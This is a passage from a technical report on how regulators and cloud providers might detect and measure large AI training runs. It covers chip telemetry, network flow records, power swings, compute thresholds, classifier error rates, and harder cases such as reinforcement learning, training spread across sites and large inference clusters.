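The amount of data sent is also a poor way to identify the gradient exchange within a training job. Pipeline traffic, which Jiang and colleagues describe as small, may be substantial in a run like Llama 3's. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the results passed from one group of layers to the next take up about 268 megabytes (8,192 tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes). If the eight chips in a server share the sending, each sends about 34 megabytes. With 16 texts per step, eight groups of layers on each chip, and traffic in both directions, the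 total is about 8.6 gigabytes per chip per step, not far below the 12.6 gigabytes of gradients.

Konishi and colleagues measured an even more lopsided case when they trained a benchmark model with 175 billion weights on 256 GPUs. On the chip they profiled, pipeline transfers took 91.2% of communication time and the data-parallel all-reduce took 3.8%. Some of the pipeline time may have been spent waiting. LLMPrism's rule could still work on such a job, since it counts the number of distinct transfer sizes and ignores total volume.

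### A shared step rhythm

One chip's record can show that its activity repeats every six seconds or so, but not whether thousands of other chips repeat at the same moments. In most large training runs they do, because no copy of the model can update its weights until all the copies have averaged their gradients, so the other chips have to wait for the slowest one.

Chips can share a rhythm while doing different things at the same instant. Later pipeline stages, for example, start their work after earlier ones, but the delay between them stays the same from step to step.

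Two unrelated jobs may have almost the same step time, for instance when two customers fine-tune the same open model on the same hardware, but their steps will drift out of sync. If one job's steps take 6.2 seconds and the other's take 0.1% longer, the second job will be half a step behind after 500 steps (about 52 minutes). Chips within one job can't drift like this because every gradient exchange resynchronizes them. A verifier could therefore tell the two jobs apart with a few hours of readings from both, provided the monitors' clocks agree to well within one step.

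Sudden stalls are another way to find out which chips belong together. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how delays spread through training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In its example, four chips pass data around in a ring and one of them sends too slowly. The next chip has to wait, then the one after it, and all four finish late. Since each chip also belongs to other groups, the delay spreads to those and can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

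Deng and colleagues report a case in which one GPU became defective and every process in the job got stuck at almost the same time. No error message appeared until the job timed out ten minutes later. The record of a healthy chip in that job would have shown only that it stopped exchanging data, which also happens when a server runs out of requests. Records from the whole group would have shown all the chips stopping together. Such interruptions are common in large runs. Meta counted 419 in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about eight a day.

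Network traffic repeats as regularly as the computation. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) finds that training traffic is predictable in fine detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable only in broad outline. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found that the transfers in some part of a training network were stable 98.82% of the time in recordings of real training, above 99% in simulations of ordinary models, and about 97.5% in simulations of mixture-of-experts models. These figures describe training well, but the comparison with ordinary cloud traffic doesn't show a verifier how regular the traffic of a large inference service would be.

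The rhythm shows up only if the records capture timing in enough detail. The network counters on SAKURAONE gave averages over about 60 seconds, and Konishi and colleagues warn that this smooths out short bursts. With a step of 6.2 seconds, each average would cover nearly ten steps and the rhythm would disappear. LLMPrism also uses a minute of data, but its flow records include the start time of every transfer.

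Across a whole facility, the shared rhythm appears as a swing in power demand. If 16,384 chips each varied by 300 watts independently, the variations would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about 38 kilowatts (300 watts × √16,384). If they all rose and fell together, it would vary by 4.9 megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings from inference, which may involve fewer synchronized servers. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large training jobs on H100s in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. In a year of grid measurements, Dominion, a utility in Virginia, recorded data-center demand that rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds. Analysts first mistook this for instability in the grid, according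 to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026). The interval fits training, but nobody has traced the swing to a particular job, and a meter at the grid connection can't always show why demand changed. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing several substations to find demand that moves together even when each one stays within its own limits, but it tests this only on a simulated grid. The signal may also fade, because utilities have started to restrict these swings. Southern Company, for example, caps a facility's swings at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which gives operators a reason to smooth them out.

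### Groups that stay together for weeks

A chip that has been busy for 54 days could have spent them all on one large training run or worked on a new small job every day. Its record shows the hours of use and perhaps some changes in activity, but not whether it was working with the same other chips throughout. Similarly, billing records can show that a large run was possible, but Heim and colleagues point out that the same chips could instead have hosted several smaller runs or a finished model.

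Repeated flow records can fill this gap. If a verifier finds the same 16,384 chips exchanging gradients in the first week and again in the sixth, the customer hasn't just used them for thousands of unrelated jobs. The group doesn't have to be identical each time, since hardware fails and operators replace it. On SAKURAONE, engineers dealt with 21 faults in three months, and three of them required new parts. If an operator swaps one eight-GPU server in a group of 16,384 GPUs, the old and new groups share 16,376 of the 16,392 GPUs that belong to either, or 99.9%. The record of a single chip in the removed server would end even though the run continued.

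Finding groups of devices that work together for a long time can help a verifier narrow the search, because few jobs are both large and long. Konishi and colleagues recorded the jobs of a single project that adapted language models for Japanese medicine. Jobs on one server made up 76.9% of the total but used only 1.8% of GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of GPU time, so a verifier could have covered most of the computing by checking only those. Of the jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week without a break.

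Those larger jobs also kept their chips busier. Median GPU utilization was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server and 17.7% for jobs on two. On this cluster, a single chip's utilization would therefore have been some evidence of the size of its job. However, these figures come from one project on one cluster, and most of the project's small jobs were tasks such as preparing data and testing models. A busy inference server or a well-tuned small training job could also have high utilization.

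Persistence is weak evidence of training unless the verifier also has the graph or the rhythm, because a popular inference service can occupy the same servers for months. Even a group of devices that keeps exchanging gradients for weeks may have trained more than one model. A change of model often changes the amount of gradient data or the length of a step, and flow records would show either change. But the Japanese project trained both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are nearly the same size, on several datasets. Successive runs like these on the same servers could easily look like one long run.

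## Counting compute and combining evidence over many chips

Rules about large training runs usually set a total number of operations that no single chip comes close to reaching. An H100 that sustains 34% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 9,400 years to perform 10^26 operations. Even if one chip's readings are perfectly accurate, a verifier also has to know how many other chips are working on the same run, and for how long.

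### How many chips a threshold implies

The number of chips a run needs depends on their peak speed, their utilization (here, the share of that speed they achieve) and the length of the run. For H100s at 34% utilization for 90 days:

- operations per chip: 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^21
- chips needed for 10^26 operations: 10^26 / (2.6 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000

This is an original calculation. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, about 60,000 H100s, for the same threshold, period and utilization. They don't state the peak speed they assumed, but their figure implies about 630 trillion operations a second, or 64% of the 989 trillion used above. This lower speed accounts for the whole difference, but it's unclear why they chose it. At 989 trillion, 60,000 chips would finish the run in about 57 days.

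Other assumptions change the answer just as much. The figures in this table are also original calculations, all for 90 days.

| Speed of each H100 | Operations per chip | Chips needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% of the 16-bit peak | 2.6 × 10^21 | 38,000 |
| 400 trillion a second, as in Meta's Llama 3 run | 3.1 × 10^21 | 32,000 |
| The full 16-bit peak | 7.7 × 10^21 | 13,000 |
| The full 8-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6,500 |

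No real run sustains the speeds in the last two rows, so a verifier can use them as upper bounds. A customer who had fewer than 6,500 H100s for 90 days can't have performed 10^26 operations in either format, whatever the job was.

At the start of December 2026, three US states had enacted laws with compute thresholds. New York's RAISE Act covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's thresholds closely follow those in New York's law and California's SB 53. Tam's *United States* reports that California's law took effect in January 2026, that New York's takes effect in January 2027, and that the proposals in Congress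 have not yet become law. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Meta's Llama 3 run falls between the two thresholds. At the reported speed, 16,384 chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 54 uninterrupted days and would need about 177 days to reach 10^26. A minute of readings from one of those chips would look the same in the 54-day run as in the 177-day run.

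Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report clusters with fast networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. A cluster of 38,000 H100s would have been well below that threshold, yet it could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues noted that the order would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

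### What a count of operations can rule out

Cloud companies can use billing records to calculate an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used for any one job. Heim and colleagues call this limit the theoretical compute budget. It is the combined peak speed of all the customer's chips, multiplied by the time and an assumed utilization. A provider can therefore rule out large training runs by most customers without classifying their work.

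The bound can be far too high if some chips sat idle or worked on other projects. Heim and colleagues also describe an empirical budget, based on measurements such as the number of instructions each chip executes or the data it moves to and from memory. Even an exact count of operations is only an upper bound on a training run's compute, because some operations may belong to other jobs.

Network layout can lower the bound further. If a customer has two groups of 20,000 chips with no connection between them, the provider has less reason to add them together. But when a run moves from one provider to another, each provider sees only part of the total. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer may be computing fast enough for a reportable run even if no single provider's total reaches the threshold.

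### When most chips are not training

A provider then has to find out whether the remaining customers are training. A flag from a classifier changes the odds of training (the probability that a chip is training divided by the probability that it isn't) as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The table, another original calculation, applies the ratio of about 32 for Rahman and Tajdari's single-chip classifier to fleets with different shares of training.

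| Share of chips that are training | Probability that a flagged chip is training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.39% of flags were correct. But 867 of their 1,404 runs were training runs, a far higher share than a verifier would find on a fleet used mostly to answer users' questions.

Suppose a verifier ran the classifier on 100,000 chips that only serve users, and it judged each chip afresh on every 30-second window of readings. Its false-positive rate of 3.06% would then produce about 3,060 false flags per window, or nearly nine million a day. For 90% of its flags to be correct when 1% of chips are training, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.11% while still catching 98.9% of training.

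These error rates come from a test corpus, and the rates in a real fleet could be higher or lower. Rahman and Tajdari ran every job on a single server with up to eight GPUs and didn't include services that answer many users at once. Their non-training runs covered fewer than 60 kinds of work, including easy cases such as idle GPUs. But almost half of their training runs were disguised, and an ordinary fleet may have few or no disguised runs.

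Raising the classifier's cut-off would reduce false flags, but the classifier would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training might accept more false flags than a cloud company would. Either user would have to adjust the probability the classifier gives for the share of chips in the fleet that are training. Because Rahman and Tajdari gave the two classes equal weight when they fitted the classifier, an output of 97% corresponds to only about a 25% probability of training on a fleet where 1% of chips are training.

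Counting compute first helps with this problem. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the states' thresholds. Suppose a provider looks only at customers with enough chips to train such a model, and half of them are training. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 then implies a 97% probability of training. The figure of one half is an assumption, but the base rate is plausibly much higher among these customers than among all customers.

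Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate could be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a provider wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declarations automatically, and investigating further when the classifier isn't confident.

### Why polling more chips isn't enough

A verifier can't necessarily get rid of these errors by taking readings from more chips. Two flags would have a combined likelihood ratio of 32 × 32, or more than 1,000, and three would exceed 30,000, but only if the chips belonged to one job and their errors were independent.

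But errors on different chips are unlikely to be independent. Chips in one job run the same software on similar data, so whatever makes one chip look like it is training probably affects the others too. For example, a service that reads long documents and writes short answers may produce false flags on all of its chips at once. Measuring the same chip again may repeat the error, because the job may look just as misleading in the next window.

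Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of readings. Suppose n readings each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent readings has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readings that would be equally precise:

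m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 chips and a correlation of 0.5, m is about 2. The table gives other cases.

| Chips in the job | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 16,384 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The verifier can't raise m above 1/r, no matter how many chips it adds. These figures are this report's own calculations and use illustrative correlations. Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure how strongly errors correlate between chips, and the true correlation probably varies by type of job.

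The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't translate directly into a likelihood ratio. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1.53% of serving jobs look like training on every chip, that the classifier wrongly flags a random 1.55% of chips in all other serving jobs, and that its misses on training jobs are random. The overall false-positive rate is still about 3.06%, and the correlation between two chips in the same serving job is about 0.49.

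A verifier now takes a majority vote among 1,000 chips in each job. The vote catches nearly every training job and removes the random false flags, but it still flags the 1.53% of serving jobs that look like training throughout. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.0153, or 65, which is only twice the ratio for one chip despite a thousand times as many readings. If 1% of jobs are training, a job flagged by the vote has a 40% chance of being training, compared with 25% for a job flagged by one chip.

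Chips from unrelated jobs are more likely to have independent errors, but their flags can't be combined in this way because they are evidence about different jobs. Checking more of these chips mainly adds chances for a false flag. With 100 such chips, none running training, the probability of at least one false flag is about 96%. A verifier who investigated every site with a single flagged chip would therefore investigate almost every large site.

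Adding a different kind of measurement can strengthen the evidence more than measuring another chip. A document-reading service may have the same power draw as a training job, but it has no gradients to average. Power readings and network records can therefore fail for different reasons, so a job misclassified from one may be classified correctly from the other.

### Two chips in step

Comparing chips can also provide evidence that no single chip's record contains. In an invented example, two chips each draw either high or low power in any given second. Each level has a probability of one half, independently of the second before, whether or not the chips are training. Even a year-long record from one chip is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

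The hypotheses differ only in how the two chips relate to each other. If the chips are training, they are always in step, and if not, they vary independently.

| Power in one second | Probability if training | Probability if not training | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Both low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| One high, one low | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each second in which the chips match doubles the odds of training. Ten matching seconds multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, but a single mismatch would rule training out.

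Real training chips would not match in every second. If they match in 90% of seconds, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a mismatch has one of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Nine matches and one mismatch would then give a combined ratio of about 40, slightly higher than that of a flag from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, even though neither chip's record is evidence of training on its own.

More chips also strengthen the evidence, but only if the verifier compares their records. Suppose training keeps eight chips perfectly in step. The probability that all eight have the same power level in a given second is then 1 if they are training and 1/128 if they vary independently, so each matching second has a likelihood ratio of 128. If the verifier instead evaluated each record separately and multiplied the results, the ratio would still be 1, even with eight thousand chips.

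The example overstates how strongly matching chips indicate training, because some other jobs also keep their chips in step. These include inference on a model split across several chips and many scientific simulations. Suppose 20% of non-training pairs are always in step. The probability of ten matching seconds without training is then about 0.2, and the ratio drops from 1,024 to about 5. More seconds or more chips can't raise it above 5, just as a larger vote couldn't remove the jobs that look like training on every chip. The verifier would need a relation that is rarer outside training, such as the regular averaging of gradients between copies of a model.

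A verifier also needs to know which chips are working together to decide which operations to add up. If 38,000 H100s all take part in the same gradient exchange, they perform about 10^26 operations in one run at 34% utilization over 90 days. If the same chips are split into ten equal groups that train separately, each group performs about 10^25 operations, so each run is well below the threshold in the state laws.

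## Cases that blur the line: reinforcement learning, training across sites and inference across a cluster

Finding the chips that belong to one run is harder when they do different kinds of work, or when they exchange data only a few times an hour. Developers already train models in both ways. They also run inference on clusters whose network traffic can be as heavy as a training run's.

### Reinforcement learning

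In pre-training, a language model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, it learns from answers that it writes itself. Developers use this method after pre-training, often to improve a model's reasoning, and repeat the same loop many times:

1. Generate: chips run the model to write several answers, or samples, for each problem in a batch.
2. Score: a program rates each sample, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.
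3. Update: chips run forward and backward passes over the samples and change the weights so that high-scoring samples become more likely.
4. Send: the chips that made the update pass the new weights to the chips that generate samples.

Generation is ordinary inference, and most of it is decode. A classifier that labels a generating chip "inference" is correct, since the chip computes no gradients and updates no weights. But the next weight update depends on the samples the chip generates, so the chip is also part of a training run.

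How much this misleads a verifier depends on how developers divide the work. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) distinguishes synchronous systems, which alternate between generating with the newest weights and training on the results, from asynchronous ones, which do both at once and may generate with outdated weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the outdated weights are often two to five updates old.

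Many synchronous reinforcement learning systems use all their GPUs for each phase in turn. Telemetry from one chip then alternates between decoding and backward passes, which are not needed to serve a chatbot. A verifier could therefore recognise training from a single chip, as long as the recording covered a whole loop.

Asynchronous systems usually have separate pools of GPUs for generation and training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, reports that the program will not start a fully asynchronous run if the two pools share GPUs. A chip in the generating pool may therefore do only inference throughout the run, in which case its telemetry would never show a backward pass, however long it was recorded.

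Developers can also run generation and training on every GPU at the same time. *CTRL* (2026) found that this kept four H100s active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two of them generated and two trained. Decode and backward passes then overlap on each chip, and a classifier trained on one kind of work at a time may not classify the mixture well.

### How much of the work is generation

Papers and reports from 2025 and 2026 give the share of generation in different units.

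| System | Unit | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous example in *CTRL* | Time in each step | About 56% |
| INTELLECT-2 | Compute | About 80% |
| ROLL Flash | GPUs, by default | 50% |

The first figure is what remains of each step after the 39% that *CTRL* gives for training and the 5% for switching between the two programs. The second comes from Epoch AI's account of INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with samples from more than 800 machines. The machines that generated samples used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model. The third is the default split in the experiments in *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system.

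Generation can take a large share of the time but a small share of the operations, because decode does little arithmetic per second. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, including a second forward pass with the current weights. If the developer used every sample, generation would account for about a quarter of the operations.

INTELLECT-2 discarded groups of samples that all had the same score, because the model couldn't learn anything from them. If Epoch AI's factor of four refers to operations, the machines generated about 12 tokens for every token used in training. If it refers to GPU time, slow decoding explains much of the difference.

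Either way, a verifier who included only the chips that a classifier labelled as training would count about a fifth of INTELLECT-2's compute. With the same split, a run of 10^26 operations would appear to be 2 × 10^25.

### What links the two pools

The generating chips need new weights after every update or every few updates, and this repeated transfer connects them to the training chips. In *Miles v0.1*, the generating programs run continuously, pausing only to receive and install new weights. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a more regular cycle. The system finishes one batch, sends the current weights to all the generating workers, then lets generation and training overlap until the next batch.

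These transfers are large. *Part II* experimented with models of 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and every copy of the model needs all of them. The samples sent back are text and much smaller. A batch of 256 samples with 11,000 tokens each is about 11 megabytes at four bytes per token, and under 300 megabytes even at 100 bytes per token. Flow records would therefore show heavy traffic in one direction at fairly regular intervals and light traffic in the other.

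An ordinary service reloads its weights when it starts a new server or when the operator releases a new version of the model, but not every few minutes on the same servers. Repeated weight transfers should therefore have a high likelihood ratio as evidence that a group of inference chips serves a training run. However, the papers on these systems are about making training faster, so it is still unclear how reliably a verifier could identify the transfers.

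A short pause in decoding together with a burst of incoming data might be a hint of training on a single generating chip. If the weights arrive through the host computer, one of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari read would include the burst. The counter wouldn't identify the sender, and a restarting chatbot server would produce a similar burst.

Reinforcement learning therefore weakens chip-level evidence more than cluster-level evidence, at least when generation and training run on separate pools of chips. But the cluster-level evidence depends on the verifier being able to observe both pools, and INTELLECT-2's generating machines were spread over the internet. The connection between generation and training is even weaker when a teacher model writes synthetic data for another model, as in Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project, because the text can be stored for months and no weights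 have to be sent back to the machines that generated it.

### Training across sites

Most large training runs use chips that are close together. *Agora* (2026), which is about pre-training over the internet, describes the prevailing approach as using a fixed pool of identical accelerators in one place, connected by a fast network, with one synchronized update per step. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and therefore an important point for verification.

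DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, relaxes this requirement between groups of chips. Researchers introduced it in 2023, and several later methods build on it. *GeoMesh* (2026) describes how each round works. All sites start with the same weights. Each site then takes H training steps on its own data, called local steps, and waits until the others have finished. For M sites, the exchange that follows is:

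- change at site m: Δₘ = weights at the start of the round − weights after H local steps
- average change: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins from those weights. The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts the total traffic between them by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss in performance.

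Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the public internet in 2024. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes another such run, which the paper called the largest of its kind in March 2026.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Operations (6 × weights × tokens) | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
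| Contributors at one time | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Synchronizing per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |

Covenant-72B's compute falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 that Epoch AI gave for the largest such runs in December 2025. It was a bigger model than its predecessors, but whether it also used the most compute depends on how one counts the earlier runs.

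### What happens to the traffic and the rhythm

Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates as well as sending them less often. They divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for a number's value and 12 for its position. They kept the rest to add to later updates. The traffic works out as follows:

- bits per weight: 64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22, compared with 32 without compression
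- data per participant per round: 72 billion × 0.22 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

A server with eight GPUs that uploads 2 gigabytes over a round of about 21 minutes averages only 1.6 megabytes a second. One chip in Meta's Llama 3 run would have sent about 2 gigabytes a second in gradients. A busy chatbot service might send several megabytes a second in text, so a participant's average upload rate no longer rules out text as the explanation.

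Other features of the traffic are still unusual. Each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes per round, which is far more than users' prompts would normally take up. The data also moved in bursts about 21 minutes apart.

All sites in the run share the same interval between synchronizations, but their steps don't have to happen at the same time within it. A verifier needs hours of records to find that interval. A one-minute recording, like the one LLMPrism used to group GPUs into jobs, would contain no synchronization about 90% of the time for Covenant-72B and 80% of the time for INTELLECT-1.

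The communication graph also looks different. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage and downloaded each other's from there, so in flow records each participant would be connected to the storage company but not to the other participants. The storage company's records could show which participants downloaded whose updates. This run wasn't secret, since a public blockchain coordinated it.

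The group also changed during the run, because anyone could join or leave. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of 16.9 in each round. A verifier who looked for the same group of chips in the first and last weeks might have found only a partial match.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google, describes a system that removes almost all shared timing between groups of chips. These groups, called learners, never wait for each other. The system divides the model's weights into 24 fragments. After each step, a learner exchanges one fragment with a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. The synchronizer can proceed with whichever learners have reported, and it gives more influence to those that have processed more data.

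In one test, Google's researchers combined two generations of TPUs, and the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, so they fell a full step behind about every five or six steps. A verifier who compared the learners' step times would conclude that they were running separate jobs. Flow records could show that the learners belong to the same job, because they all keep exchanging data with the same synchronizer. Unlike with INTELLECT-1, even a short recording should include some of these exchanges.

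Google's researchers compared the method with ordinary training only on fairly small models, with up to 9 billion weights, and found similar quality. They tested its resistance to hardware failures with up to 2.4 million simulated chips, but used only around a thousand real ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a training run for a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

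### What remains visible at each site

Each site still trains in the ordinary way between synchronizations. Google's paper describes a learner as a smaller version of a conventional data-parallel job that averages gradients at every step. A learner with thousands of chips would have the same communication graph and step rhythm as any other training run of that size.

Some signs may even be clearer on a single chip. In Covenant-72B, eight GPUs divided up the whole model, so each one updated about 9 billion weights per step, around 360 times as many as one chip in the Llama 3 run. The update therefore took longer and should be easier to detect, but it came only about once every 40 seconds, so a five-second recording like Gargiulo and Kulp's would usually miss it.

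Covenant-72B's GPUs also moved their optimizer state out of memory to make room for synchronization, then brought it back while they exchanged updates. A monitor that tracked memory use or host traffic over several rounds might detect this pattern too.

Training across sites therefore only slightly weakens evidence from a chip or from within one site, but it makes estimates of the whole run much less reliable. If the ten separate groups of H100s in the earlier 90-day example merged their weights every half hour, they would be training one model with about 10^26 operations instead of ten models with about 10^25 each. Chip readings could be almost identical in the two cases, so the verifier would have to find the exchanges between sites to tell them apart.

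### How close these runs are to the thresholds

Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and about one two-hundredth of the threshold in the US states' laws. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs, but that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. It would reach fixed compute thresholds sooner. If compute grew 20-fold a year from the level used for Covenant-72B, decentralized runs would reach 10^25 operations in about one year and 10^26 in a little under two.

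Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. For comparison, it points to folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. A network as fast as folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold but not the states'. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's existing equipment could far exceed both.

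Dividing a run across sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. It extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations for the same performance. That is far beyond the tested range, but it suggests that a highly dispersed run would need more hardware than a centralized one, so a verifier would have more hardware to find.

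*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, warning that verifiers could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Epoch AI's figures make this seem unlikely in the near term for volunteers and small companies, but large companies are a different case. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centers and could split one enormous run among ten of them. A verifier could easily find data centers that large, but would still have to establish whether the chips at all ten were working on the same model.

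### Inference across a cluster

Large-scale serving poses almost the opposite difficulty, because it can have many of the network features of training without any training. DeepSeek's service for its V3 model is a well-documented case. It uses groups of 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decode, so one group of each kind would fill 22 eight-GPU servers.

The traffic within a group can be heavier than gradient traffic. DeepSeek's technical report gives the model 58 mixture-of-experts layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. In each of those layers, a chip sends the token's numbers to eight experts and gets eight sets of results back. Assuming one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

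58 × 8 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) ≈ 10 million bytes per token

Each chip also hosts experts for other chips' tokens. If, for illustration, every chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, each would send about 10 gigabytes a second and receive about as much. That is five times what a chip in the Llama 3 run would have sent in gradients, so a verifier can't assume that the busiest network belongs to a training run.

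Chips in a decode group also share a rhythm. They frequently wait for each other because a token can't move to the next layer until its experts have returned their results. This rhythm is much faster than in training. If users receive 20 tokens a second and the model produces one token at a time, a decode step takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for a training step in the Llama 3 run.

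Serving can therefore have a dense communication graph, a shared rhythm and, if the service remains popular, a stable group of chips. None of these alone is good evidence of training.

Serving has no backward pass, so it lacks the second exchange of tokens' data and the weight updates. It also doesn't average gradients between copies of the model. DeepSeek, for example, could add a second decode group to serve more users without the two groups ever exchanging data.

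Splitting prefill and decode can connect these separate groups, so a verifier may not be able to recognise serving by their small size. After a prefill group processes a prompt, the decode group needs the KV cache. If any prefill group can send a cache to any decode group, 100 groups of each kind form one connected network of 17,600 GPUs, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3. A method like LLMPrism's, which groups chips by chains of transfers, would probably treat them all as one job.

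The direction and size of transfers could distinguish this network from a training run. Caches go mainly from prefill to decode, while gradient averaging sends data around the whole group. Caches also grow in proportion to the length of the prompt, whereas gradient exchanges stay the same size from step to step because they depend on the number of weights. For Llama 3 405B, a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces a cache of about 4 gigabytes across all the chips that hold the model. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache heavily, so its transfers would be smaller, but they would still vary with prompt length.

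Chip readings also become somewhat less useful, because a prefill chip that never decodes resembles the harder comparison in Gargiulo and Kulp's test, though their classifier still got most of those recordings right. Cluster-level evidence loses more of its value here if it consists only of traffic volume, rhythm or group size. It has to include the direction and purpose of the transfers to make up for that loss.

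The same kind of deployment can also generate samples for reinforcement learning. Its internal traffic could be the same in both uses, so the verifier would again have to look for new weights arriving from a training pool.

### The dispute over the boundary

Most monitoring proposals focus on training because regulators assume that dangerous capabilities mainly arise there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* challenges this assumption, warning that the training-inference boundary may stop being reliable. A developer can improve a finished model's results by having it reason for longer or write many answers and choose the best, and neither adds to its training compute. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does, typically using less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A rule that counts only large training runs would miss all of these changes.

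According to the paper, classifiers may also become less accurate as training and inference grow more alike in design. Better classifiers wouldn't fully solve the problem in reinforcement learning. Even a perfect one would label a chip that is generating outputs as "inference", and the regulator would still have to decide whether that chip's operations count towards a training threshold.

One option is to measure computation in general and rely less on the line between training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses FlexHEG, a proposed security processor that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and reliably record the chip's work. If declared jobs accounted for all of the chip's operations, the operator could prove that it had done nothing else. This could also make limits on inference enforceable, but the design is at an early stage.

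O'Gara and colleagues argue that frontier systems are the greatest concern because they raise the ceiling of dangerous capabilities, and that only a handful of developers build them, typically with more than 100,000 H100s. Longer reasoning and fine-tuning also need a capable model to start from. On this view, large training runs still deserve attention, and the boundary remains useful for finding out who is creating such models, even though it can't cover everything people later do with them.

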